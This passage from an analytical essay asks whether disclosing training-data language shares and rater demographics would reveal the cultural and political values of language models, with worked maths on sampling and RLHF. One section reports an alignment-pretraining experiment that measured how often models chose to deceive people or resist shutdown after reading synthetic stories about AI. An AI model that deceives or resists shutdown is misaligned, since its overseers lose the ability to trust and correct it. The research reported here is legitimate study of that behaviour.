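All of these figures describe datasets that people chose to share. Commercial developers may keep better internal records, but nobody outside can check.

### Whose text is it?

Some of the blanks are there because the answer is hard to find, even when the task is only to count languages. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers use automatic classifiers, and a classifier that is very accurate overall can still fail badly on a small language.

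Suppose a crawl of 1 billion pages contains 100,000 in Kashubian. A classifier recognises 95% of them, but also labels one in every thousand other pages as Kashubian. It finds 95,000 real pages and about 1 million false ones. The developer then reports about eleven times the true amount, and more than nine-tenths of the text counted as Kashubian is something else, quite possibly Polish. These numbers are invented, but in general, the rarer the language, the more the false matches outnumber the real pages.

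Even a correct count of languages would not measure culture. An Indonesian translation of an American self-help book would count as Indonesian, and a Jakarta columnist's English essay would count as English. Country is also a crude guide to culture. Díaz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that online crowdsourcing participants in poorer countries were disproportionately young, educated men from the local elite.

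Developers usually don't know who wrote their pretraining text. Bender and Friedman concede that precise demographic information may be unavailable for web text. A developer could have a model guess each writer's ethnicity or religion from their prose, but the guesses would often be wrong, and compiling them for millions of people would itself be a privacy problem. Bender and Friedman advise stating plainly that the information is missing, which is more informative than not mentioning it. If a rule required developers to disclose authors' backgrounds, they could honestly report only "unknown" for most of the corpus.

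Synthetic text has no population of origin, so counting it separately from human writing solves only part of the problem. The developer can disclose which model wrote it and with what prompts, but that model learned partly from other models' output, so tracing the text's sources may mean going back through several generations of poorly documented systems.

Annotators are the easiest group to describe because whoever pays them can ask about their backgrounds, but publishing the answers can compromise their privacy. If a developer publishes the age, gender and ethnicity of 40 people who rate answers in Bulgarian, and only one is a Roma woman over 60, her colleagues will recognise her. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking annotators for permission, and Díaz and colleagues ask for aggregated statistics only. These precautions obscure the smallest groups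 most, which are often the groups whose absence a rule about value bias is supposed to reveal. Headcounts can also mislead, because ten Kenyans in a pool of a hundred annotators might do 1% of the rating or 60% of it.

### Two per cent or twelve and a half?

"Share of the training data" has several meanings, and they can differ several-fold. The most important difference is between the share of a language in the collected text and its share of what the model actually reads. Developers often show a model small languages more often than their raw share would imply. A common method is temperature sampling, in which the probability *p* of drawing text in a language depends on the language's raw share *q*:

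*p* ∝ *q*^α

The developer chooses α, usually between 0 and 1. The model is trained on languages in proportion to the text available when α = 1, and on equal amounts of each when α = 0.

For example, a corpus that is 98% English and 2% Bulgarian has a raw ratio of 49 to 1. Raising that ratio to the power α = 0.5 means taking its square root, which gives 7 to 1. Bulgarian therefore gets one part in eight, or 12.5% of training. The table shows other choices of α, assuming that the corpus has 1 trillion tokens and that the model reads 1 trillion tokens in total.

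| α | Bulgarian share of training | Average times the model reads each Bulgarian text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 23.7% | 11.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 25 |

The developer could truthfully publish either 2% or 12.5%. The 12.5% figure is closer to what shaped the model, but it makes the Bulgarian text look more varied than it is, because training repeats the same 20 billion tokens. If those tokens came mostly from a few news sites, sampling them more often would add no new Bulgarian points of view. Readers need to know both the sampled share and the amount of distinct text.

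A language's share also depends on the unit of measurement, because many models split words in smaller languages into more tokens. If a model used 1.3 tokens for an average English word and 2.6 for a Bulgarian one, a corpus that was 2% Bulgarian by words would be 3.9% Bulgarian by tokens. A developer could also count before or after removing duplicates and low-quality pages, and could report pretraining alone or include post-training, where the mix may be quite different. If a rule required "language shares" without specifying these choices, nobody could compare the figures across companies.

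### How much access a reader needs

Readers may want to check even a well-defined figure, because it comes from the developer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (January 2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford, sorts data transparency into levels by what the developer hands over. The first two columns of the table below follow their scheme, and the last applies it to culture.

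| Level | What an outsider gets | What it could show about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of size, sources, synthetic data and filtering | Languages and types of source, in the developer's words |
| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of collection, consent, licences, vendors, contracts and data workers | Where annotators live and what they earn |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether a particular Indonesian newspaper is there, but not how much it counts |
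| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or the prompts used to generate it | Estimated shares, if the sample is random and large enough |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset for one or more stages | Any share an analyst can define |

Shen and colleagues then compare the levels with lawmakers' goals and find three gaps. The first, which they call the specification gap, is that rules often require too little information to achieve their goals. A level 1 description is enough to show that a developer drew on varied sources, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the full data to judge whether the data represents a group of customers or society at large. Current rules on training data mostly require only a level 1 description. On this analysis, even an accurate table of languages could not establish that a corpus is representative.

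An auditor can estimate how much of a corpus is in each language without an enormous sample. If 2% of the documents are Bulgarian, a random sample of 10,000 would give an estimate between about 1.7% and 2.3% in 95% of cases. But it would contain only about 200 Bulgarian documents, and perhaps a handful on divorce or religion. To study values, the auditor would have to sample extra documents from each language. The auditor, not the developer, would also have to draw the sample, and draw it from the text as used in training, after filtering and reweighting.

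A developer can give extra weight to minority views in a lopsided dataset, or train a biased model on a balanced one. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. If they are right, even full access to the training data would not establish whether the model is biased, which is what users care about.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires of companies and what anyone makes them do. Companies might publish nothing, or what they publish might be false. California's AI data law names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect cases to go through the state's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the failure to disclose had itself cost them money, which would be very hard for an Indonesian speaker who objects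 to a chatbot's answers about marriage.

Food labels show how hard it can be to check disclosures for accuracy. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless gave up random sampling as a way to verify labels. Training data would be harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but no comparable test exists for the languages in a finished model's training data.

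The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change behaviour. For a disclosure to change behaviour, readers have to understand it, have a better product to switch to, and put enough pressure on companies to make improvement worthwhile. Shen and colleagues doubt that any of these conditions holds for AI, partly because most developers pretrain on as much of the internet as they can get. They would rather aim disclosures at intermediaries than at consumers.

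### What outsiders can check from the model alone

Most readers currently have to take a summary on trust. In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain that when they grade the EU summaries, they assume an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. This is reasonable because they cannot see the data, but it means a high grade is not evidence that anyone checked the languages. Gebru and colleagues also acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

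A tester who has access to a model but not its training data can look for traces of particular documents. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it saw in training, so the tester can compare a suspect document with similar text that the model can't have seen. The tester can also give the model the start of a passage and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Both methods sometimes miss text that was in the training data and sometimes flag text that wasn't. A model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. Even a correct match doesn't identify the source, because the same article often appears on many sites.

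An outsider can more easily confirm that a named source is in the training data than show that a list of sources is complete, because finding a missing source requires knowing what to look for. Neither check measures proportions. Finding a Sofia newspaper in the data wouldn't show whether Bulgarian made up 0.1% of the corpus or 5%. The model's fixed list of tokens gives indirect evidence, since developers usually build it from the most frequent letter sequences in a sample of text. Many long Bulgarian fragments in the list suggest that the sample contained a good deal of Bulgarian, but developers can train the model on a different mix.

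Facts about annotators are almost impossible to test, because questioning a chatbot cannot establish what its raters earned or where they lived. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to false claims about annotators may have to start with complaints from the workers or vendors.

Stronger checks need preparation before training starts. A publisher can plant unique strings of text, called canaries, in its pages and later test whether a model recognises them. This could prove that a developer used the pages, unless the developer's filters removed the strings. Cryptography could go further by letting a developer publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset in advance, then prove that every training step used only data matching the fingerprint. This would stop a developer from showing auditors one corpus and training on another, but someone would still have to inspect a sample to learn what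 the corpus contains. Making such proofs efficient enough for large models is still a research problem.

### The trade-secret objection

Developers object that the composition of their data helps make their models better than their rivals'. This argument has already weakened one law. Shen and colleagues describe how California's bill changed as critics raised concerns, including trade secrets, and lobbyists warned of harm to competition. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

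The objection has some merit even for languages. In the example above, a rival that saw both the raw share of 2% and the sampled share of 12.5% could work out that α was 0.5. Readers need both figures for an accurate picture, but publishing them would reveal one of the developer's choices, though probably a minor one. How a company filters web pages, which sources it favours and how it generates synthetic data are likely to be worth much more, and a table of language shares rounded into bands would reveal little about these. The objection is much stronger against publishing samples or the full data, which readers would need to judge representativeness.

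An auditor could inspect training data confidentially and publish only whether the developer's table was accurate. A US court has already allowed copyright holders suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, and an auditor could work under similar conditions. Better technical methods might eventually let outsiders verify a claim without seeing the data. For now, confidential inspection looks more practical, but it needs inspectors who understand both training pipelines and the languages in question. Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts, if any, and even fewer of them are likely to read Indonesian.

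## Does the makeup of the text determine a model's values?

Confirming that 2% of a corpus was Bulgarian would help reduce value bias only if the figure helped predict how the model answers questions about, say, marriage or immigration. Experiments show that changing the training text can change a model's dispositions, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that giving a language a larger share of the text brings a model's values closer to those of the people who speak it.

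### What happens when researchers change the text

The cleanest test is to train otherwise identical models on different text and compare them. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did an early version of this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected six bodies of text of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They removed posts and articles that a classifier flagged as hateful, then continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each body of text. They gave the resulting models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to score a respondent from −10 to 10 on a social scale and an economic scale.

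Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa went from 2.97 on the 20-point social scale, a conservative score, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. More partisan text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes. Yet the conditions favoured a large effect, because the partisan text came last and no other text was mixed in with it. A commercial model's corpus probably contains all six kinds of text together.

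In more recent work, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The four main versions differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, that showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

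The researchers then described situations in which an AI assistant could, for example, deceive people or resist shutdown, and counted how often each model chose the bad option. They had written synthetic documents for some of these situations but not for others.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
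| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is strong evidence that a small amount of text can change a model's dispositions. The last column shows that the model did not just memorise the right answers. The harmful documents had a much weaker effect, which did not carry over to new situations.

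All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, although it had behaved worse before. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Someone who knew about those stories but had not tested the finished model would probably have expected it to behave worse than the ordinary one.

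When the text was added also mattered. In another version, the researchers added only half a billion tokens about well-behaved AI, all in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, this model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% they got by spreading about ten times as much synthetic text over all of pretraining. Half a billion tokens is about 0.09% of the model's training text, a share that would appear as zero in most tables of a corpus's makeup.

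These results are about how an AI system treats its developers and users, and they may not carry over to views on divorce. The synthetic documents described how AI assistants behave, which is also what the test measured. Indonesian web pages mostly express what Indonesians think rather than what an AI assistant should think. A model could learn a lot about Indonesian opinions from them without adopting those opinions. So the experiment shows that pretraining text can shape values, but not that ordinary text from a culture gives a model that culture's values.

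### Comparing open corpora with their models

A few developers publish their models and their training data, so researchers can check whether a model leans the same way as its data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three open models whose corpora do not overlap: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. They took large samples of the English documents and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

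| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
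| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine-tenths of every dataset was neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the imbalance was greatest in post-training.

The researchers also compared the corpora's and the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A corpus's score on an issue was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. With 70 documents for and 30 against, the score would be 0.4. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each. The corpus and model scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

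This figure is weaker support for disclosing what is in a corpus than it first appears, because the four pretraining datasets were too alike to help much in telling models apart. Their average correlation with one another was 0.96, so predicting Falcon's positions from OLMo's corpus would probably work nearly as well as predicting them from Falcon's own. Each correlation between a model and its corpus also rests on only eight issues, and Pythia's, at 0.66, was not statistically significant. Pythia leaned slightly towards restricting migration while the other models opposed restrictions, even though its corpus leaned the same way as theirs. This may be noise, because Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

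Ceron and colleagues show that the models share a political lean, that the similar kind of data they are trained on has a matching lean, and that OLMo 3 had this lean before post-training began. They say these correlations do not establish that changing the data would change the models.

For text from governments, content may matter more than quantity. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this comparison is correlational. In two audits of commercial models, they also found that questions in Chinese brought more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in pretraining corpora across 114 languages, so it is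 not confined to China's part of the web.

A table of language shares would not distinguish a state news agency's articles from a dissident's blog. If a developer raised the Chinese-language share of its corpus by adding official news, its disclosure would look more balanced, but the model might move towards the views of the Chinese government rather than those of Chinese people.

### Does more text in a language bring agreement with its speakers?

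The usual argument for disclosing language shares is that a model trained on more Danish text will answer more like a Dane. Researchers can't test this directly on commercial models because developers don't publish the shares. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested the related claim that models that are better at a language agree more with its speakers. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

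The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to write down the replies. They never named a country, so the language of the question was the only clue to whose opinions to imagine. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then ranked the topics by support and compared the ranking with real survey results from the countries where people speak the language.

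| Language | Gemma: does ability go with agreement? | OpenAI: does ability go with agreement? | Models closer to US than to local values |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | Yes (0.11) | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | Yes | Unclear (0.089) | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | Yes | Unclear (0.009) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | Yes | No, the reverse (−0.19) | 5 of 6 |

The numbers in brackets are regression coefficients, and those marked "unclear" could easily be due to chance. For English, "local" means the English-speaking countries taken together.

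Gemma models match the values of a language's speakers more closely as they get better at the language, but OpenAI's models mostly do not. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that learning a language may bring a weak model closer to its speakers' values up to a certain point, after which other things matter more. If so, the link between language skill and values would be weakest for the most capable models, which are the ones most people use.

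The Dutch result does not fit well with the idea that quantity of text drives agreement. Dutch has about four times as many speakers as Danish and presumably far more text online, yet more of the models leaned American in Dutch than in Danish. Whether a model gave consistent answers to the same question predicted agreement better than its language ability did. The best match with a population was only about 0.4, so some differences between languages may be noise.

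More text in a language probably makes a model more accurate about the places where people speak it. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups. Models fluent in a language often did badly on questions about its culture, in a pattern consistent with uneven coverage in the training data. But a model that can describe what Indonesians believe about marriage may still give a different answer when a user asks for its own view.

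### What regional models show

Regional models ought to be the best case for the language-share theory, because their developers add local text on purpose. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones, using 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. They measured each model's lean like this:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

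Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Suppose Indian and American answers to a question are 0.5 apart, and a model's answers are 0.4 from the Indian ones and 0.3 from the American ones. The model's lean is (0.6 − 0.7) ÷ 0.5 = −0.2, or a fifth of the way from neutral to fully American.

None of the six Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, which came closest of the six to India on a separate map of cultural values, had an average lean of −0.22, more American than the Mistral model its developers started from. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". Among Americans, 63% said "very bad", and Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on that answer. When asked in Hindi, two models leaned towards India, but only by 7% and 4%.

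Regional training did not reliably add knowledge either. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the global models they were built on, using questions about Indian customs. Three of the four did worse after regional training, and one fell from 57% correct to 45%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that adding local text to a finished model will give it local values. They are weaker evidence against the importance of pretraining, since at least four of the six models started from a pretrained global model. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining, and call for more of it. Pretraining two large models that differ only in how much Indian writing they are trained on would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

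Evidence from models built outside the United States supports the same conclusion, although *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) rightly warns that a developer's location is not evidence of a model's values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model presumably trained on a good deal of Chinese text. With no instructions about culture, its answers were 52 points from American answers and 258 from Chinese ones. GPT-5's were 87 and 237 points away, respectively, so on this measure DeepSeek was closer to American answers than GPT-5 was.

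Some evidence does favour the language-share theory. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer as particular people from Egypt and the United States, described by traits such as age, region and social class. They then compared the answers with those the real people had given to the World Values Survey. One model, AceGPT, is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English text, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training fairly well.

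| Model | Match with Egyptians | Match with Americans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 64.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2, mostly English | 46.3 | 63.1 | 16.8 |
| AceGPT, Llama 2 plus Arabic and English | 47.8 | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| mT0-XXL, a more even mix of languages | 45.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 |

The two models with more non-English text have smaller gaps, as the theory predicts. But AceGPT's gap shrank mostly because its match with Americans fell by about 10 points, while its match with Egyptians rose by only 1.5. The gain with Egyptians was nearly 5 points when the researchers asked in Arabic. The model with the most even mix of languages matched Egyptians worst. The test also measures whether a model can imitate an Egyptian when told to, which depends on the model's knowledge as well as its own bias.

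Other small studies don't easily fit a simple rule. *Self-Alignment* (2024) found that BLOOMZ, a model designed to be multilingual, had the worst match with local values in every language tested. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) gave a small multilingual model further training on one of two collections of text. Its values mostly moved closer to survey results with either collection, which suggests that the content of the text was not the main cause. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) looked for linguistic properties of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese training sets that would predict how well models did on cultural tests, and found none that did so consistently. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American ones on one questionnaire, a result that a table of its training languages would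 not have led anyone to expect.

### Why the link is loose

Models transfer what they learn between languages. If a model has read a hundred times as much English as Hindi, it can use patterns from English to write better Hindi, and it may carry over attitudes too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models gave mostly secular and individualist answers in nearly all of the five languages it tested, although some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

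What a model learns from text in one language does not fully carry over to its answers in another. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how appropriate models' answers were for Arab users on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 when asked in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. The amount of Arabic text in the training data may therefore affect answers in Arabic more than answers in English, and an Arab user who switches between the two languages will get somewhat different answers.

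Text translated into a language also doesn't necessarily reflect the values of its speakers. Developers often align non-English models with English examples of preferred answers, sometimes after translating them. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) aligned Japanese models with mostly English material. The models' grasp of everyday Japanese morality improved, but less than when Jinnai trained them on Japanese moral judgments. Only some of the moral content seems to carry over from English.

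Synthetic text has a similar effect, because it reflects the preferences of whoever selects it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), a mostly theoretical study, examines what happens when people choose the outputs they like and developers train the next model on them. It warns that this can amplify the selectors' biases, and gives the example of a collection of AI-generated images chosen by people mostly from rich Western countries. Bulgarian text written by an older model may likewise reflect that model's biases.

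Quality filters could plausibly shape a model's values, but the evidence is thin. Developers often train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a good example, such as an encyclopedia article, and discard much of the rest. That would favour educated writers, whose views are already closer to the models' answers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes how a filter for "bad words" in C4, a widely used web corpus, left models less able to process text from some groups of people. But Ceron and colleagues found that corpora filtered quite differently leaned in the same direction on all eight policy issues and differed only in how strongly. Filters may change whose writing represents a language more than they change the overall political direction.

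Post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse the values a model picks up in pretraining. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that models reflect the values of their creators, and argues that post-training is a likelier cause than the choice of web text, since developers are unlikely to manipulate a corpus that large. This is an inference, because the developers disclose little about either stage. It also fits poorly with OLMo 3, which leaned in the same political direction before and after post-training. Perhaps the broad Western tilt that nearly all models share comes from pretraining, while most of the smaller differences between them come from post-training, which includes people's ratings of model answers.

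### Is representative data necessary or sufficient?

Shen and colleagues claim that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. They base this on argument rather than experiment, and the support for "not necessary" differs from the support for "not sufficient."

The claim that representative data is not sufficient is the stronger half of the argument, partly because "representative" is ambiguous. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes data that matches a population from data that covers all the kinds of cases in it. A corpus that matched the world's population would be only about 0.1% Bulgarian, which might be too little to learn from. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) makes the same point about a group that is 5% of a population. Even a model trained on a proportional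 sample will probably work less well for that group.

Models also tend to exaggerate majorities. If 60% of the text on a question favours one answer, a model that always gives the likeliest answer will choose it every time. The views in the other 40% will be missing from its answers, even though the data represented them fairly. Sarvam-M's 98% on military rule looks like an extreme case, since its answers were far more one-sided than those of either Indians or Americans.

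Shen and colleagues support the claim that representative text is "not necessary" by pointing out that developers can reweight their data. This shows that the text developers collect need not be representative. It doesn't clearly show the same for the text the model learns from, because reweighting, such as showing a model Bulgarian pages six times as often, makes that text more balanced. The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports the claim better. They kept all the unhelpful web text, added 1% of other text, and got a much larger improvement than they did by filtering.

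The claim is probably right, but it does not make the data irrelevant. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet knowing whether someone smokes greatly improves an estimate of their risk. The question for a disclosure rule is whether knowing the languages in a corpus improves an estimate of the model's values by a similar amount.

### What could a reader predict from language shares?

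Suppose the Jakarta bank had an accurate table of the languages in each of two models' training data and knew nothing else about the models. It could predict fairly well which one writes better Indonesian, and probably which one knows more about Indonesia. Its best guess about their values would be that both lean Western. That would usually be right, but the bank could have guessed it without the tables.

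The tables would have to show which model is closer to Indonesian opinion more reliably than that guess. If one corpus had 1% Indonesian text and the other 2%, the bank's choice would probably be little better than random, because differences in sources, translation and post-training could easily outweigh the extra text. If the shares were 0.01% and 20%, choosing the second model would be reasonable, at least for questions in Indonesian. The results for AceGPT suggest a modest advantage, but those for the Indian models suggest that even this choice could be wrong.

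This judgment rests on indirect evidence, since none of these studies compared the values of many models with the actual share of each language in their training data. If developers had to publish those shares, researchers could make that comparison, which is a reason to require disclosure even if the result were discouraging. Researchers would also need to know what developers add late in training, because a table of languages would count the half-billion tokens that changed the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' model only as English.

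## Do the people who rate answers determine a model's values?

Raters have some influence on a model's values, but the instructions they follow, the answers they choose between and the training method also shape the result, and any of these can matter more than the raters' nationality. Developers can find out who rated their models' answers, though they can't say much about who wrote the web. If the raters' values passed straight into the model, the Jakarta bank would learn more from a table of raters' backgrounds than from a table of languages.

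### From ratings to behaviour

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near their elderly parents, and at first it recommends each option half the time. The developer shows both answers to annotators, and 80% prefer the one that recommends the job.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, *r*. The scores have to reproduce the annotators' choices through this formula:

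share preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

For a share of 80%, the gap between the two scores must be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Left unrestrained, this training tends to produce strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training goal becomes:

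average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the answers match their starting values and grows as they move away from them. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the share of annotators who preferred it.

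With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a majority of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and the model recommends the job 94% of the time. If the less popular answer scores zero, that rate earns 1.07 points after the penalty, compared with 1.01 for matching the annotators' 80% and 1.04 for always recommending the job.

A developer that published "80/20" would therefore mislead readers, who would expect the model to suggest staying near one's parents in one conversation out of five rather than one out of 17. A penalty of 0.5 is also unusually heavy, since Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the model would give the minority's answer about once in a million conversations.

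The table shows how often the trained model would recommend the job under other assumptions.

| Annotators who prefer the job | Starting model recommends the job | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 10% | 31% | 64% | 99.999% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 99.99% |

The same 80/20 split among annotators can produce a model that recommends the job 4% of the time or practically always. With a heavy penalty for departing from the starting model, that model largely determines the outcome, so what it learned earlier can outweigh the annotators' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the trained model never gives an answer that the starting model never gave, however many annotators like it.

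With a light penalty, the model almost always recommends what most annotators prefer. Suppose 80% of American annotators prefer the job and 80% of Indonesian annotators prefer staying near the parents. In a pool that is 10% Indonesian, 74% of all annotators choose the job, and at β = 0.1 the model recommends it more than 99.9% of the time. Raising the Indonesian share to 40% only lowers that figure to 92%, while raising it to 60% lowers it to 8%. This hypothetical example shows why a modest improvement in the published makeup of a pool might hardly change the model.

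Slocum and colleagues propose a version of the method that separates the penalty's two functions, keeping the model near its starting point and keeping its answers varied. With one setting, the model's answers match the raters' split, apart from the influence of the starting model. They got the best results from a compromise, because quality fell when they pushed for full variety. Some exaggeration of the majority may even be useful, since raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the dataset they trained on, and much of that was probably noise. Readers couldn't tell from a published split whether the 20% chose carelessly or out of religious belief.

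All of this describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer.

### Who the raters are

The best-known account of a rating pool is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. In a voluntary survey, 22% of respondents gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

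The percentages probably come from only about 18 people, which would make "22% Filipino" four people. The nationality figures fit that number of replies, and OpenAI received 19 replies to a satisfaction survey it sent out at the same time. OpenAI had also chosen its contractors with a screening test, partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers about which content was sensitive. Four young graduates selected this way do not represent Filipino opinion in general.

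Annotator pools also change quickly. Two years earlier, OpenAI had reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that its annotators were more likely to be White and American. If annotators' nationality determined a model's values, one might expect the models to have moved towards Southeast Asian values between the two papers. Nobody seems to have reported such a shift, but it would have been hard to detect because the models differed in so many other ways.

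OpenAI tested whether its results depended on these particular people. It split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on, so changing the raters made little difference. But OpenAI did not report forming the groups by nationality or belief, and most of the prompts asked for things like summaries and stories, on which people in Manila and Ohio may well agree.

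Some evidence supports the other side. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that the answers of OpenAI's models were closer to the opinions of the annotators' demographic groups after this kind of training. This is a correlation, and educated young people could also have had more influence through the example answers or the web text.

A much richer record of raters comes from researchers rather than a developer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, including samples from Britain and the United States chosen to match the census. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants came from 75 countries, and the two national samples had 300 people each. Participants described their values and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. They then started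 conversations on topics of their choice, many of them controversial, and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

PRISM links every rating to an anonymised profile, so a researcher can check whether religious participants preferred different answers about abortion. A table of raters' nationalities doesn't allow this because it doesn't show who chose which answer. But PRISM covers only English-speaking crowdworkers, so its Indonesian participants are probably not typical of Indonesians.

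### How much does a rater's background explain?

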